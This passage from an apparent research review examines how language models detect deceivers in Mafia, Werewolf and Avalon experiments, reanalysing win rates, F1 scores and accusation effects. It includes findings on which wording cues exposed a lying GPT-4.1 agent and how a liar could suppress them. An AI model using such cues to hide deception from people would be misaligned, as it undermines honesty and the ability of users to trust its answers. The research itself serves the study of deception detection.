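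Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, because GPT-4 Turbo found at least one mafia member in 52 per cent of the GPT-4o records and 59 per cent of the human ones. That difference is within the margin of error, even if every record is treated as independent evidence. On the fourth day, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate was higher for the GPT-4o games, though only nine of those and eight human games lasted that long. The GPT-4o transcripts are also much longer, at about 29,500 words per game by the published averages, compared with about 430 for the human games.

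GPT-4 Turbo's written explanations mix behavioural evidence with shallow cues. In one, it suspected an innocent player partly because many others had voted against him. In another, it correctly named River as mafia but chose Elliot as the partner, citing Elliot's accusation of and vote against River. Mafia members rarely vote against each other, so this should have counted in Elliot's favour.

### A puzzle with a provable answer

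It is hard to know how much a perfect reader could have worked out from the record of an ordinary game. *SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the players with scripts. In each round, every player states that some other player is or isn't the Criminal. Investigators always tell the truth, and the Criminal may lie. A Rumormonger holds a card reading "Investigator" but makes randomly true or false statements. A Lunatic holds a card reading "Criminal".

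The model reads the statements as one of the players, whose card may be wrong. It must identify the Criminal and its own true role. A search program checks that each puzzle has exactly one solution. For eight of the twelve models tested, the table gives the percentage of six-player puzzles in which the model named the right Criminal. Each figure comes from 500 puzzles and has a margin of error of about 4 points.

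| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.3 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.4 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.4 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 72.3 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3 | 74.3 | 87.6 |

Xu and colleagues warn that the scores after one round already reflect the role shown on the model's card. The card reads "Criminal" in half of the puzzles and is right in half of those. A model that named itself as the criminal whenever its card read "Criminal", and otherwise picked one of the other five players at random, would be right 35 per cent of the time. Most first-round scores are close to that.

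The improvement after the first round is better evidence that the models use the growing record. Every puzzle lasts three rounds and has one Criminal, so the improvement can't come from short games dropping out or from models naming more suspects. But it could come from a simple tally of accusations, which would probably also become more accurate as statements accumulate, because Investigators never lie.

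Training a model to reason at length made far more difference than size. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, but R1 gained 36 points between the first and third rounds, while V3 gained 23 and finished far behind. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat Qwen2.5 72B by 28 points despite being less than half its size. Llama 3.3 70B finished only 5 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o and the larger Llama gained nothing from the third round.

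Models without this training almost never worked out that their own card was wrong. They kept their starting role even when the other players' statements ruled it out, much as an agent might keep its first impression of another player. Part of the failure may come from a lack of clues. A Lunatic can learn the truth when an Investigator says that the Lunatic isn't the Criminal, but a Rumormonger gets no such direct clue.

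People answered both questions correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 29 per cent for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues also tried set reasoning procedures, such as having a model revise its own answer or debate copies of itself. These raised a weaker model's score by 4 to 8 points but made no clear difference to DeepSeek-R1's.

### Avalon records, mission by mission

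Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on *AVCORP*, a collection of 250 five-player games of Avalon with two Evil players and no special roles. Software generated the teams, votes and mission results, and language models wrote the conversations. After each mission, the model being tested takes the position of a Good player, the Investigator, and names the suspected Evil players.

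The answers receive an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the named players who are Evil, and recall is the share of the Evil players who were named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model names three players, including both Evil players, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Naming two of the four other players at random gives an expected F1 of 0.5. Naming all four gives 0.67, although it doesn't identify which players are Evil.

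The table covers 25 games that Saad and colleagues set aside for testing. The best of the trained detectors is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training on a version of the test in which it also had to identify the conversational tactic each player was using.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.073 | 0.172 | 0.507 | 0.490 | 0.545 |
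| Qwen3-8B, also naming tactics | 0.222 | 0.353 | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Best trained detector | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.832 | 0.885 | 0.927 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.615 | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.733 | 0.550 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.760 | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| Number of games | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

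#### Why Qwen3's score rises

Qwen3-8B's score rises from 0.073 to 0.545 mainly because it names more players. The published averages imply that after the first mission it named only five players across 25 games, two of them Evil. After the third mission it named 25 players, 19 of them Evil. After the fifth it named 13 players in the ten remaining games, nine of them Evil.

An agent that named players at random would be right half the time. Qwen3 got 7 of 13 names right in the first two rounds and 40 of 57 in the last three. This improvement was much smaller than the rise in its F1 score. Even its final F1 score of 0.545 is lower than an agent would get by naming everyone.

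Some of the improvement may come from mission results, since each failed mission rules out some pairs of players. But mission results alone leave a single possible pair in only 12 of the 250 games. Picking at random among the remaining pairs would solve about 32 per cent of all games.

The four leading models solved between 48 and 72 per cent of the test games, naming both Evil players and nobody else at the end. They probably used the conversation as well as the results, although votes and leaders' team choices also carry information. An observer can also weigh the possible pairs by how likely the results would be under each, as in the worked example, instead of picking a pair at random.

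Saad and colleagues estimate the value of the conversation from reference answers that solve 93 per cent of the games. That figure is probably too high, because the model that selected the answers knew the roles. GPT-5.4 wrote two answers for each round without seeing the roles, and the judging model chose between them. When both answers met all the quality criteria, which happened 79 per cent of the time, the judge was instructed to prefer the one closer to the truth.

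#### Why the leading models get worse at the end

All four leading models scored lower in round 5 than in round 3. Only ten games lasted until round 5, but the models also got worse within those ten games, so the change in the sample does not fully explain the drop. The published scores imply that at least 19 of the 20 players Claude Opus 5.5 named after the fourth mission were Evil, compared with 14 of the 20 it named after the fifth. The other three models also identified fewer Evil players after the fifth mission than after the fourth.

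The most likely reason is that the models no longer had the full record. Their input contained the votes and missions of the latest three rounds, the latest conversation and their own notes from the two previous rounds. After round 4, the input no longer included the first mission, and after round 5 it no longer included the second either. A model kept what it had learned from those missions only if it was in the notes. Losing the first mission also distorted the observer's later judgement in the worked Avalon example. However, ten games are a small sample, and all four models read the same ones.

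Qwen3's results also depended on its notes. It solved 24 per cent of the test games with its own notes and 72 per cent with the reference answers as notes. Copying the previous reference answer would also have solved 72 per cent, so Qwen3 could have improved this much without reasoning well.

#### What training added

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the other 225 games. The model first learned to imitate the reference answers. Then it wrote 16 answers to each question, and a training method called GRPO reinforced the ones that earned the highest rewards.

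The choice of rewards had a large effect. The original rewards gave partial credit for naming extra players, and Qwen3 learned to name about three per round, although there are always two Evil players. Its F1 at the end of the game rose to 0.78, but it named exactly the right pair in only a third of the games. Revised rewards, given for judging each player correctly and for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones, raised that share to 64 per cent. The best detector, which also identified tactics, reached 72 per cent.

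Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 72 per cent of the games, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 64 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 48. With 25 games, the margin of error is about 18 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Saad and colleagues also trained the best detector only once. They trained another set-up three times, by imitation alone, and its scores ranged from 24 to 56 per cent.

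The trained detectors may also have learned patterns specific to this collection. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the conversations from instructions that gave each speaker's role and a tactic. For example, only Good players could receive the tactic "evidence sharing", and only Evil players could receive "misframing". A detector could learn how GPT-5.2 writes an Evil player and apply this to the test games without following the argument.

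Saad and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to people, using 20 games between six human players from the collection behind *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*. Untrained Qwen3 had an F1 of 0.46, or 0.43 when it also named tactics. The trained detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.60. However, labelling all five suspects Evil would score 0.57, since two of them are.

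Most of this gain also came from naming more players. In the version without tactics, recall rose from 0.37 to about 0.6 or 0.7, while precision fell from 0.63 to between 0.49 and 0.58. Precision stayed above the 0.40 expected from naming players at random, so the detectors had some ability to pick out Evil players. But there is little sign that training on artificial games improved this ability when the players were people.

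### Surface cues that give liars away

Shallow cues can work well when they appear in a liar's wording. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two agents about a fictional crime. GPT-4.1 played both agents, one required to answer truthfully and the other free to lie. Visitors could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one was the liar.

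The players were right in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6 per cent, just above chance. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on four features of the agents' replies: length, hedging words such as "perhaps", question marks and ellipses. It identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of sessions it had not been trained on, 19 percentage points more than the players.

The lying agent asked the player a question three times as often as the honest one. It hedged in 30 per cent of its replies, compared with 17 per cent for the honest agent, and its replies averaged 71 words instead of 75. Choosing the agent that wrote fewer words would have identified the liar 60.8 per cent of the time.

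None of these features requires understanding the crime or whether the agent's story is consistent. The statistical model also had an advantage over the players, who had no examples to learn from, because it was trained on hundreds of sessions labelled with the liar's identity. Candussio and colleagues then tested it on sessions with the same three stories and the same language model. The result therefore shows that this liar had recognisable habits, but not that the same cues would expose another liar. A liar instructed to write confidently and ask no questions could remove the strongest cues.

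The players at the festival could question the suspects, unlike the reader of a fixed record, but asking more questions didn't help. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time. Players who asked about specific facts of the crime did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because both agents knew those facts equally well. Players who directly accused an agent were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the others. That difference is just small enough to be due to chance, but an accusation also gave the liar an opportunity to deny it convincingly.

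## Experiments on what changes a model's suspicion

When a model names the right deceiver from a game record, any part of the record could have led it to that answer. Researchers can narrow down the cause by measuring the model's suspicion just before and after a single event. They can also change the rules so that a familiar cue no longer points to the deceivers. In both kinds of experiment, many models follow accusations or suspicious behaviour too readily, though the newest ones give much more weight to who is speaking.

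### One accusation at a time

Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the discussions in their 200 Werewolf games for messages that cast suspicion on a player. It found 1,224, some directly accusing the player of being a werewolf and others only raising the possibility. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 messages, and their labels matched Claude's on 144.

Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. For each message, the model being tested takes the position of a surviving village-side player and reads what that player has seen so far. It rates the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then rereads that history along with the message and its two ratings, and reports how far the message shifts its belief about each player, also from −3 to +3.

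The main experiment covered 29 models with public weights, from 1 to 120 billion parameters. Eleven ran both with and without reasoning mode, which makes 40 configurations. Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on six closed models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

#### Suspicion before the accusation

Before they read the accusation, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true werewolves an average of 0.80 points higher than true villagers. The gap was about 1.3 for models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 for the closed models. A model that judged at chance would show no gap, so these gaps contradict the claim that detection stays at chance at every size.

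The gap doesn't show how the models told the roles apart, because the observing player was sometimes the seer or may have heard the seer announce a result. These shortcuts can't by themselves explain why larger models did better, because all the models read the same histories.

Familiarity with the text might explain part of this result. Six of the seven models that played the games also appear on the list of tested models, although Yang and colleagues describe the two groups as distinct. All six have at least 20 billion parameters, so some of the larger models were judging conversations they had helped to write.

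#### Suspicion after the accusation

The table gives the average change in suspicion after a message, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion. Trusted accusers are those the model had rated −3 or −2, and distrusted accusers are those it had rated +2 or +3. The first four columns of figures show the change for the target, and the last shows the change for the distrusted werewolf who made the accusation.

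| Models | Target of trusted villager | Target of trusted werewolf | Target of distrusted villager | Target of distrusted werewolf | Distrusted werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5–9B | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| 10–29B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 30B and above | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 | 0.87 |

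Following an accusation isn't always a mistake. Take the first day of such a game, after one villager has died. Suppose that a villager is twice as likely to accuse a given werewolf as a given villager, and that a werewolf never accuses its partner but otherwise chooses evenly. If nothing else separates the players, Bayes' rule gives a village-side observer these results:

- If the accuser has a 10 per cent chance of being a werewolf, the target's probability rises from 48 to 61 per cent.
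- If the observer knows nothing about the accuser, whose chance is then 40 per cent, the target's probability rises only from 40 to 42 per cent.
- If the accuser has an 80 per cent chance of being a werewolf, the target's probability falls from 30 to 15 per cent.

Suspicion falls because deceivers seldom accuse their partners, which is also why A's accusation helped to clear D in the Avalon example. The observer should therefore become more suspicious of someone accused by a trusted player, barely change its view if the accuser is unknown, and become less suspicious if the accuser is distrusted.

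The closed models come close to this pattern. When a werewolf made the accusation, their suspicion of the target rose by 0.81 if they trusted the accuser and by 0.05 if they were undecided, and fell by 0.62 if they distrusted the accuser. The smallest models became more suspicious of the target in all three cases, by 0.72, 0.50 and 0.30. Open models with at least 30 billion parameters fall in between. They slightly resisted accusations from werewolves they distrusted, but their suspicion of the target still rose by 0.60 when they were undecided. These points can't be converted into probabilities, so only the direction and relative size of the changes can be compared with the calculation.

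#### What counts against full accumulation

Across the 40 open configurations, an accusation from a trusted player raised suspicion of the target by 0.94 if the accuser was on the village's side and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players may be mistaken or lying. But an observer that has already made the mistake of trusting a werewolf should respond to the werewolf's accusation much as it would to a trusted villager's.

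In a separate comparison, suspicion rose by 0.94 when a trusted villager was right about the target and by 0.96 when the villager was wrong, so the content of the message gave the models little help in telling correct accusations from wrong ones. A model that checked the stated reasons against the game history might have responded more strongly to the correct accusations, but nobody has measured whether the messages contained enough information for such a check.

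The last column shows the clearest failure. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters became less suspicious of a player they had just rated a probable werewolf because that player had accused somebody. By the calculation above, an accusation should lower an 80 per cent chance of being a werewolf only to 78 per cent. These models had some knowledge of the players' roles from the history, but a single accusation partly overrode it.

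Larger open models did not share this failure, and the closed models used the accuser's identity much better. When a werewolf directly accused a player, the closed models became slightly less suspicious of that player (−0.13) and more suspicious of the werewolf (+0.50). When a villager made the accusation, they became more suspicious of the accused player (+0.52) and less suspicious of the villager (−0.26).

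#### Limits of the measurement

Yang and colleagues showed models their earlier ratings to focus attention on the message, and acknowledge that this may have anchored the answers. Asking how far a message shifted a belief may also have led models to assume that it should. Even so, "no change" was the most common response, at 33 per cent for the smallest models and 42 per cent for the largest open ones. The experiment included only suspicions and accusations, with no neutral remark from the same player as a baseline.

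The results also don't separate accusations against trusted players from accusations against distrusted ones. Accusing a player whom everyone has good reason to trust should count against the accuser. Some of the closed models' increased suspicion of werewolves may come from such cases. That would be good reasoning, but of a different kind from distrusting whoever they already suspected.

The trends with model size are less certain than they look. For distrusted werewolf accusers, the rank correlation between a model's size and its change in suspicion of the target was −0.37 (p = 0.018). This test treats all 40 configurations as independent, although 22 of them are the same 11 models run twice. The closed models can't extend the trend because their developers don't publish model sizes, and the figures for these models come without margins of error. All the evidence comes from one game, Werewolf.

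### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, a village does well by voting out whoever looks most suspicious, whatever the reason. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) removes this shortcut by adding a Jester. The Jester wins only by being voted out, and both other teams then lose. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf, and the others have to consider why a player looks suspicious before they vote.

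The game has ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. It has no seer to give the village reliable information. The same model plays every role. In half the games, the Jester receives a list of lessons that the model wrote after earlier games. The table shows who won in each set of ten games.

| Model | Jester has lessons | Jester wins | Village wins | Werewolf wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
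| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Jester won 60 to 70 per cent of games in four of the six sets and 33 of the 60 games overall. Each set had only ten games, so its win rate is a rough estimate. Seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true rate between 40 and 89 per cent.

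The lessons appear to have helped DeepSeek's Jester most. About 71 per cent of them recommended behaving like a werewolf, for example by deflecting attention from the main suspect. GPT-4.1's lessons did not seem to help in the ten-game sets, but in a larger rerun its Jester won 63 per cent of 32 games without lessons and 93 per cent of 30 games with them.

Mittal also ran 11 games with GPT-4.1 in which an extra villager replaced the Jester, and the village won all of them. A village that eliminated a player at random each day would win about 30 per cent of such games if the doctor saved nobody, so GPT-4.1 could find werewolves, at least when it also played the werewolves. With the Jester, its villages won 28 to 35 per cent of games, depending on which of Mittal's two counts one uses.

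#### How well a village could do against the Jester

A village might identify all three deceivers and still be unable to tell which one was the Jester, so the Jester's win rate is a less direct measure of failure to reason about other players' aims than Mittal assumes. Werewolves and Jesters drew similar suspicion, averaging between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while villagers and doctors averaged between 0.22 and 0.51.

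If such a village votes out the three deceivers in random order, it wins only when the Jester is last in that order, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the Jester wins. DeepSeek's and Llama's Jesters won half of their 40 games, fewer than the two-thirds this calculation predicts. The comparison is rough because werewolves sometimes helped the village by killing the Jester at night, but these results could have occurred without any failure of reasoning by the villagers.

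GPT-4.1's results suggest a clue to which player is the Jester. Its Jester spoke on the first day in 13 of the 20 games in the table, and the players voted the Jester out that day in all 13. If they had chosen at random among three equally suspicious players, this would have happened in only four or five games. The Jester must have stood out even more than the real werewolves did. The villagers could have asked why a player would want to attract so much attention, but they voted for the most suspicious player.

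#### Why the werewolves joined the vote

The decision should have been easier for the werewolves. A werewolf knows who its partner is, so any other player who looks like a werewolf must be the Jester or a villager, and it has no reason to help remove a possible Jester. GPT-4.1's werewolves still joined the others in voting to remove the Jester on the first day in 13 of 20 games, or 60 to 70 per cent of each set. At least one werewolf voted to remove the Jester on the first day in 20 to 30 per cent of DeepSeek's games and 30 to 40 per cent of Llama's.

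The werewolves might have lost even if they had refused to vote for the Jester. If a villager died during the first night, nine players remained, and the six on the village's side could have supplied the five votes needed to remove the Jester. The werewolves' votes are therefore better evidence of how they reasoned than of why they lost.

The players might have misunderstood the rules. The instructions for every role except the Jester warn that removing the Jester makes everyone else lose, and the Werewolves' instructions also say not to vote for someone who seems "too suspicious". Mittal concludes that the players knew the rule but failed to act on it. The 11 games without a Jester give this conclusion some support, since they show that GPT-4.1 could follow the general rules, but they don't test whether it understood the extra one. Mittal did not ask the players what would happen if the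 Jester was removed.

The instructions also conflict. They tell a werewolf to blend in perfectly and think like a real villager, and on the first day the real villagers were voting for the Jester. A werewolf that gave too much weight to blending in would join them, even if it knew the rule and recognised the Jester.

Another possibility is that the werewolves could not recognise the Jester. To test this, Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 games and name the hidden roles. It labelled the Jester correctly 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for villagers. A judge who assigned the actual roles at random would identify the Jester about 10 per cent of the time, because only one player in ten is the Jester. Mittal instead compares the result with 25 per cent, the rate expected from choosing evenly among four roles.

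Even if the judge performed at chance, a better reader might have found useful information in the transcripts. The judge also worked from the public transcript, while a werewolf knows who its partner is. The simplest explanation for GPT-4.1's votes is still that they follow suspicious behaviour, because this accounts for both the villagers' and the werewolves' choices. However, this explanation hasn't been distinguished from the possibility that the model handles conflicting instructions poorly.

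### Whether the first day decides the outcome

Mittal also reports that suspicion on the first day contains almost all the information needed to predict whether the Jester will win. If this is right, players may be forming an early impression and ignoring later events. The table gives the average first-day suspicion of the Jester. GPT-4.1 is missing because its losing Jesters made no statements that day.

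| Model | Jester has lessons | Games the Jester won | Games the Jester lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Jesters who went on to win attracted more suspicion than those who did not in three of the four sets. In the fourth, where DeepSeek's Jester had lessons, they attracted slightly less, although Mittal states that the pattern holds in every set. Each average comes from three to seven games.

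First-day suspicion also partly measures the outcome itself, because many Jesters won on the first day, when the players who had just rated them as suspicious voted them out. No later evidence could have affected those games. A fair test of first impressions would use only games in which the Jester survived the first vote, and compare suspicion on the first day with suspicion on the second.

GPT-4.1's silent Jesters add little evidence, because some may have been dead before the discussion began. The werewolves killed the Jester at night in six of the seven games that GPT-4.1's Jester lost, and any Jester killed on the first night had no chance to speak. Mittal attributes the silence to low bids for a turn in the discussion and treats it as a perfect predictor of defeat.

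The same problem affects the claim that werewolves soon corrected their mistake. The share of GPT-4.1's werewolves voting for the Jester fell from 60 per cent on the first day to 13 per cent on the second and zero on the third. By then, the Jester had usually left the game, so the werewolves could no longer vote for it.

Across all three models, average suspicion of the werewolves rose from 0.70 on the first day to 0.85 on the second and 0.93 on the fifth. The villagers' average stayed between 0.25 and 0.38. Mittal interprets the rise as a gradual accumulation of evidence, which doesn't fit well with the idea that suspicion depends only on first impressions. But the later figures come only from the games that lasted that long. The software also showed players earlier deception assessments of whoever was speaking, and seeing these repeatedly could have sustained or increased their suspicion.

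### Knowing a rule and applying it

Mittal's explanation of the werewolves' votes requires that a model can know what another player wants without using that knowledge to choose an action. Researchers have built tests for this outside hidden-role games. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes one, SimpleToM, which uses two-sentence stories about everyday situations in which somebody lacks a piece of information. For example, a product in a shop might have a hidden defect. The story never states what the customer knows or believes.

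Each story has three questions. The first asks whether the person is likely to be aware of the key fact, and the other two test whether the model can use the answer to predict what the person will do and to judge the behaviour. A model that passes only the first can identify what people know but fails to apply it.

A similar test would clarify the result with the Jester. Before the vote, a researcher could ask a copy of each werewolf what happens if the players remove the Jester, which player would benefit from looking guilty, and whom it plans to vote for. If the copy answered the first question wrongly, the werewolf misunderstood the rule. If the copy identified the Jester and still planned to vote for that player, the werewolf knew who the Jester was but didn't act on it.

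Recent models may have less trouble with such inferences. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue game in which two players with different information have to coordinate their choices. Only the leading models coped with the tasks' varying demands. Most failures came from losing track of who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as shared. A werewolf could make the same error by forgetting that the villagers don't know who its partner is.

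Success in that game is evidence against the broad claim that language models can't reason about what others know. But the players want the same result, so it doesn't show that a model can understand someone who is trying to mislead it. The three models Mittal tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would treat a Jester.

*InMind* (2025) follows one experienced human player through 30 six-player games of Avalon, with notes on the player's strategy in each round and reflections after each game. Models have to match these notes to the right situations, recognise the player's style and infer the roles as the game continues. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, often relied on lexical cues, which can produce a correct answer without any understanding of the player's strategy.

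Saad and colleagues included such reasons in their collection of Avalon records. Before each of the Investigator's statements, the record gives a level of suspicion and a belief about each of the other players. For the most strongly suspected players, it adds a second-order belief about what the suspect thinks somebody else believes. Researchers could use these steps to find out whether a model goes wrong in judging a player or in working out what that player is trying to make others believe.

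### Names, speaking order and tone

A direct test for shallow cues would change a detail unrelated to a player's role and leave the rest of the record alone. It could swap two players' names throughout, or reword a confident statement to sound hesitant. An agent that relied on behavioural evidence should still reach the same conclusion. *InterIntent* (2024), which uses Avalon to test whether models understand intentions, cites several studies in which models' theory of mind weakened under broadly similar stress tests. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mittal altered the records in this way, but their results provide some indirect evidence about each cue.

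In Mittal's original games, the Jester had the same name throughout each set, so GPT-4.1's werewolves could have been voting against a name rather than reacting to behaviour. When Mittal assigned the roles at random in every game, the werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 72 per cent of games without lessons and 93 per cent with them. A fixed preference for one name therefore can't explain these votes, though names could still have a smaller influence.

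The night kills in the original games are harder to explain. If GPT-4.1's werewolves killed the Jester on the first night in all six of the games mentioned above, they did so before anybody had spoken. If they had chosen at random among the eight possible victims, they would have killed the Jester in only two or three of 20 games. The difference could be due to a preference for a particular name or position in the player list, or to luck.

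Mittal's figures on speaking order are evidence against a simple rule of suspecting whoever speaks late. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from 0.70 for statements in the first third of a day's discussion to 0.83 for those in the last third, and suspicion of Jesters rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Suspicion of villagers stayed about the same, at 0.27 and 0.25. If speaking late raised suspicion by itself, the villagers' scores should have risen too. However, players chose when to bid for a turn and had more to respond to later in the day, so early and late statements also differed in content.

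The random speaking order in Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia games doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because the last speaker could still answer the others. Isolating it would require presenting the same statements in a different order, and the statements would have to make sense in both orders.

Yang and colleagues labelled two kinds of message that differ in tone, direct accusations and voiced suspicions. The open models' suspicion of the target rose by 0.98 on average after a villager made a direct accusation, and by 0.49 after a villager only voiced a suspicion. When the speaker was a werewolf, the figures were 0.74 and 0.30. Firmer wording therefore went with about two to two and a half times as much influence for both roles.

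A firm accusation may also contain better evidence. A seer who has found a werewolf has good reason to be direct, and a werewolf pretending to be the seer will probably copy that style. The closed models responded less to firmness. A villager's direct accusation raised their suspicion of the target by 0.52, compared with 0.34 for a milder one, and neither kind raised it when it came from a werewolf. Rewriting the same accusation in both styles would show how much of the remaining difference comes from tone.

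## Adding belief trackers, memory or training

A language model may need help to accumulate evidence as the observer in the worked Avalon example did. Some researchers have built software that does part of this for the model, and others have trained models to do it themselves. If either approach improves detection, the original model was probably weak at whatever the software or training supplied.

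However, an addition often does more than one thing. A program that tracks failed missions only organises evidence the model already had, but one trained on thousands of human games also adds knowledge of how liars behave. A program that chooses the votes prevents the model from casting votes that don't match its suspicions.

### GRAIL, a probabilistic graph for Avalon

GRAIL, the agent built by Rahimirad and colleagues, plays for the Good side in six-player Avalon. A small neural network uses the teams, votes and mission results so far to estimate how likely each of the other five players is to be Evil. A factor graph, which links uncertain quantities through rules, then combines these estimates under the rule that exactly two players are Evil.

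Suppose the network gives players P, Q, R, S and T probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The score of a possible Evil pair is the product of its members' probabilities of being Evil and the other three players' probabilities of being Good. To judge P, the method compares the best pair that includes P with the best pair that doesn't:

- P–Q: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.188
- Q–R: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.035

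P's probability of being Evil is then 0.188 ÷ (0.188 + 0.035), or about 0.84. Summing over all ten pairs, as in the worked example, would give 0.77, so this shortcut can produce overconfident beliefs.

The language model handles the conversation. For each player, it reads the chat and GRAIL's current belief, then answers whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. The software turns the answer into a small adjustment, which can be larger later in the game. GRAIL follows a fixed rule and proposes or approves a team only if it believes every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The overconfidence therefore matters little, and GRAIL can't vote against its beliefs.

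#### Results against other agents

Rahimirad and colleagues compared GRAIL with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and with ReCon, an agent that prompts an ordinary language model several times per turn. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1. The table shows the percentage of games each Good team won, out of 20 per pairing.

| Good team | Random Evil | ReCon Evil | DeepSeek-R1 Evil | o4-mini Evil |
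|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95 | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| ReCon | 80 | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| o4-mini | 70 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1 won 57, a difference well within the margin of error, so the full R1 model played about as well without a graph. Carminati and colleagues calculated that a perfect Good team would win a third of games against the best possible Evil team. GRAIL and R1 both won far more than that, so the Evil teams they faced must have left more evidence than they needed to.

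Smaller models did need the help. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced R1 (671 billion parameters) with distilled versions of 70 and 8 billion parameters, which were trained to imitate it, the agent played poorly. GRAIL won more games with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than the agent did with the 70-billion-parameter version of R1.

Among agents without the graph, the one using the 405-billion-parameter Llama won less often than the one using the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the chat logs, the larger model's Good agents gave in when Evil players asked to join the team.

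#### Which part did the work

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, GRAIL still won 75 per cent of games when its beliefs did not draw on anything the players said. The public record must therefore have contained most of the evidence needed in these games. When beliefs came only from the language model's reading of the chat, results depended heavily on the model's size.

This comparison doesn't show why the smaller models fail without the graph. The network learned from human games how each role votes and plays, which a small language model may not know. But the puzzle about Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve requires no such knowledge, and the distilled models failed it too, so they also have trouble combining evidence. Rahimirad and colleagues kept the fixed voting rule in every version, so it may also have contributed to GRAIL's success.

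GRAIL is better at judging players than at convincing them. When one GRAIL agent joined three ReCon agents, the Good team's win rate rose from 15 to 20 per cent against ReCon and stayed at 25 per cent against o4-mini. One GRAIL agent made little difference because the others could outvote it. With three GRAIL agents, the team won 40 per cent of games against ReCon and 90 per cent against o4-mini.

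#### Playing with and against people

In the human study, three agents and one human formed the Good team against two human Evil players, who didn't know that agents were taking part. Good teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67 per cent), and those with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27 per cent). The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and the true win rate with GRAIL could be between about 42 and 85 per cent. Rahimirad and colleagues used o4-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1, which had nearly matched GRAIL, because DeepSeek-R1 was too slow and unreliable for live play.

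The votes give clearer evidence of detection. GRAIL was more accurate than the human Good players at approving teams without an Evil member and rejecting the others (p = 0.007). Its beliefs were less certain than in games between agents, and the language model's reading of the chat mattered more. People apparently left fewer clues in their votes and missions than language models did.

### Constraints and weighted claims

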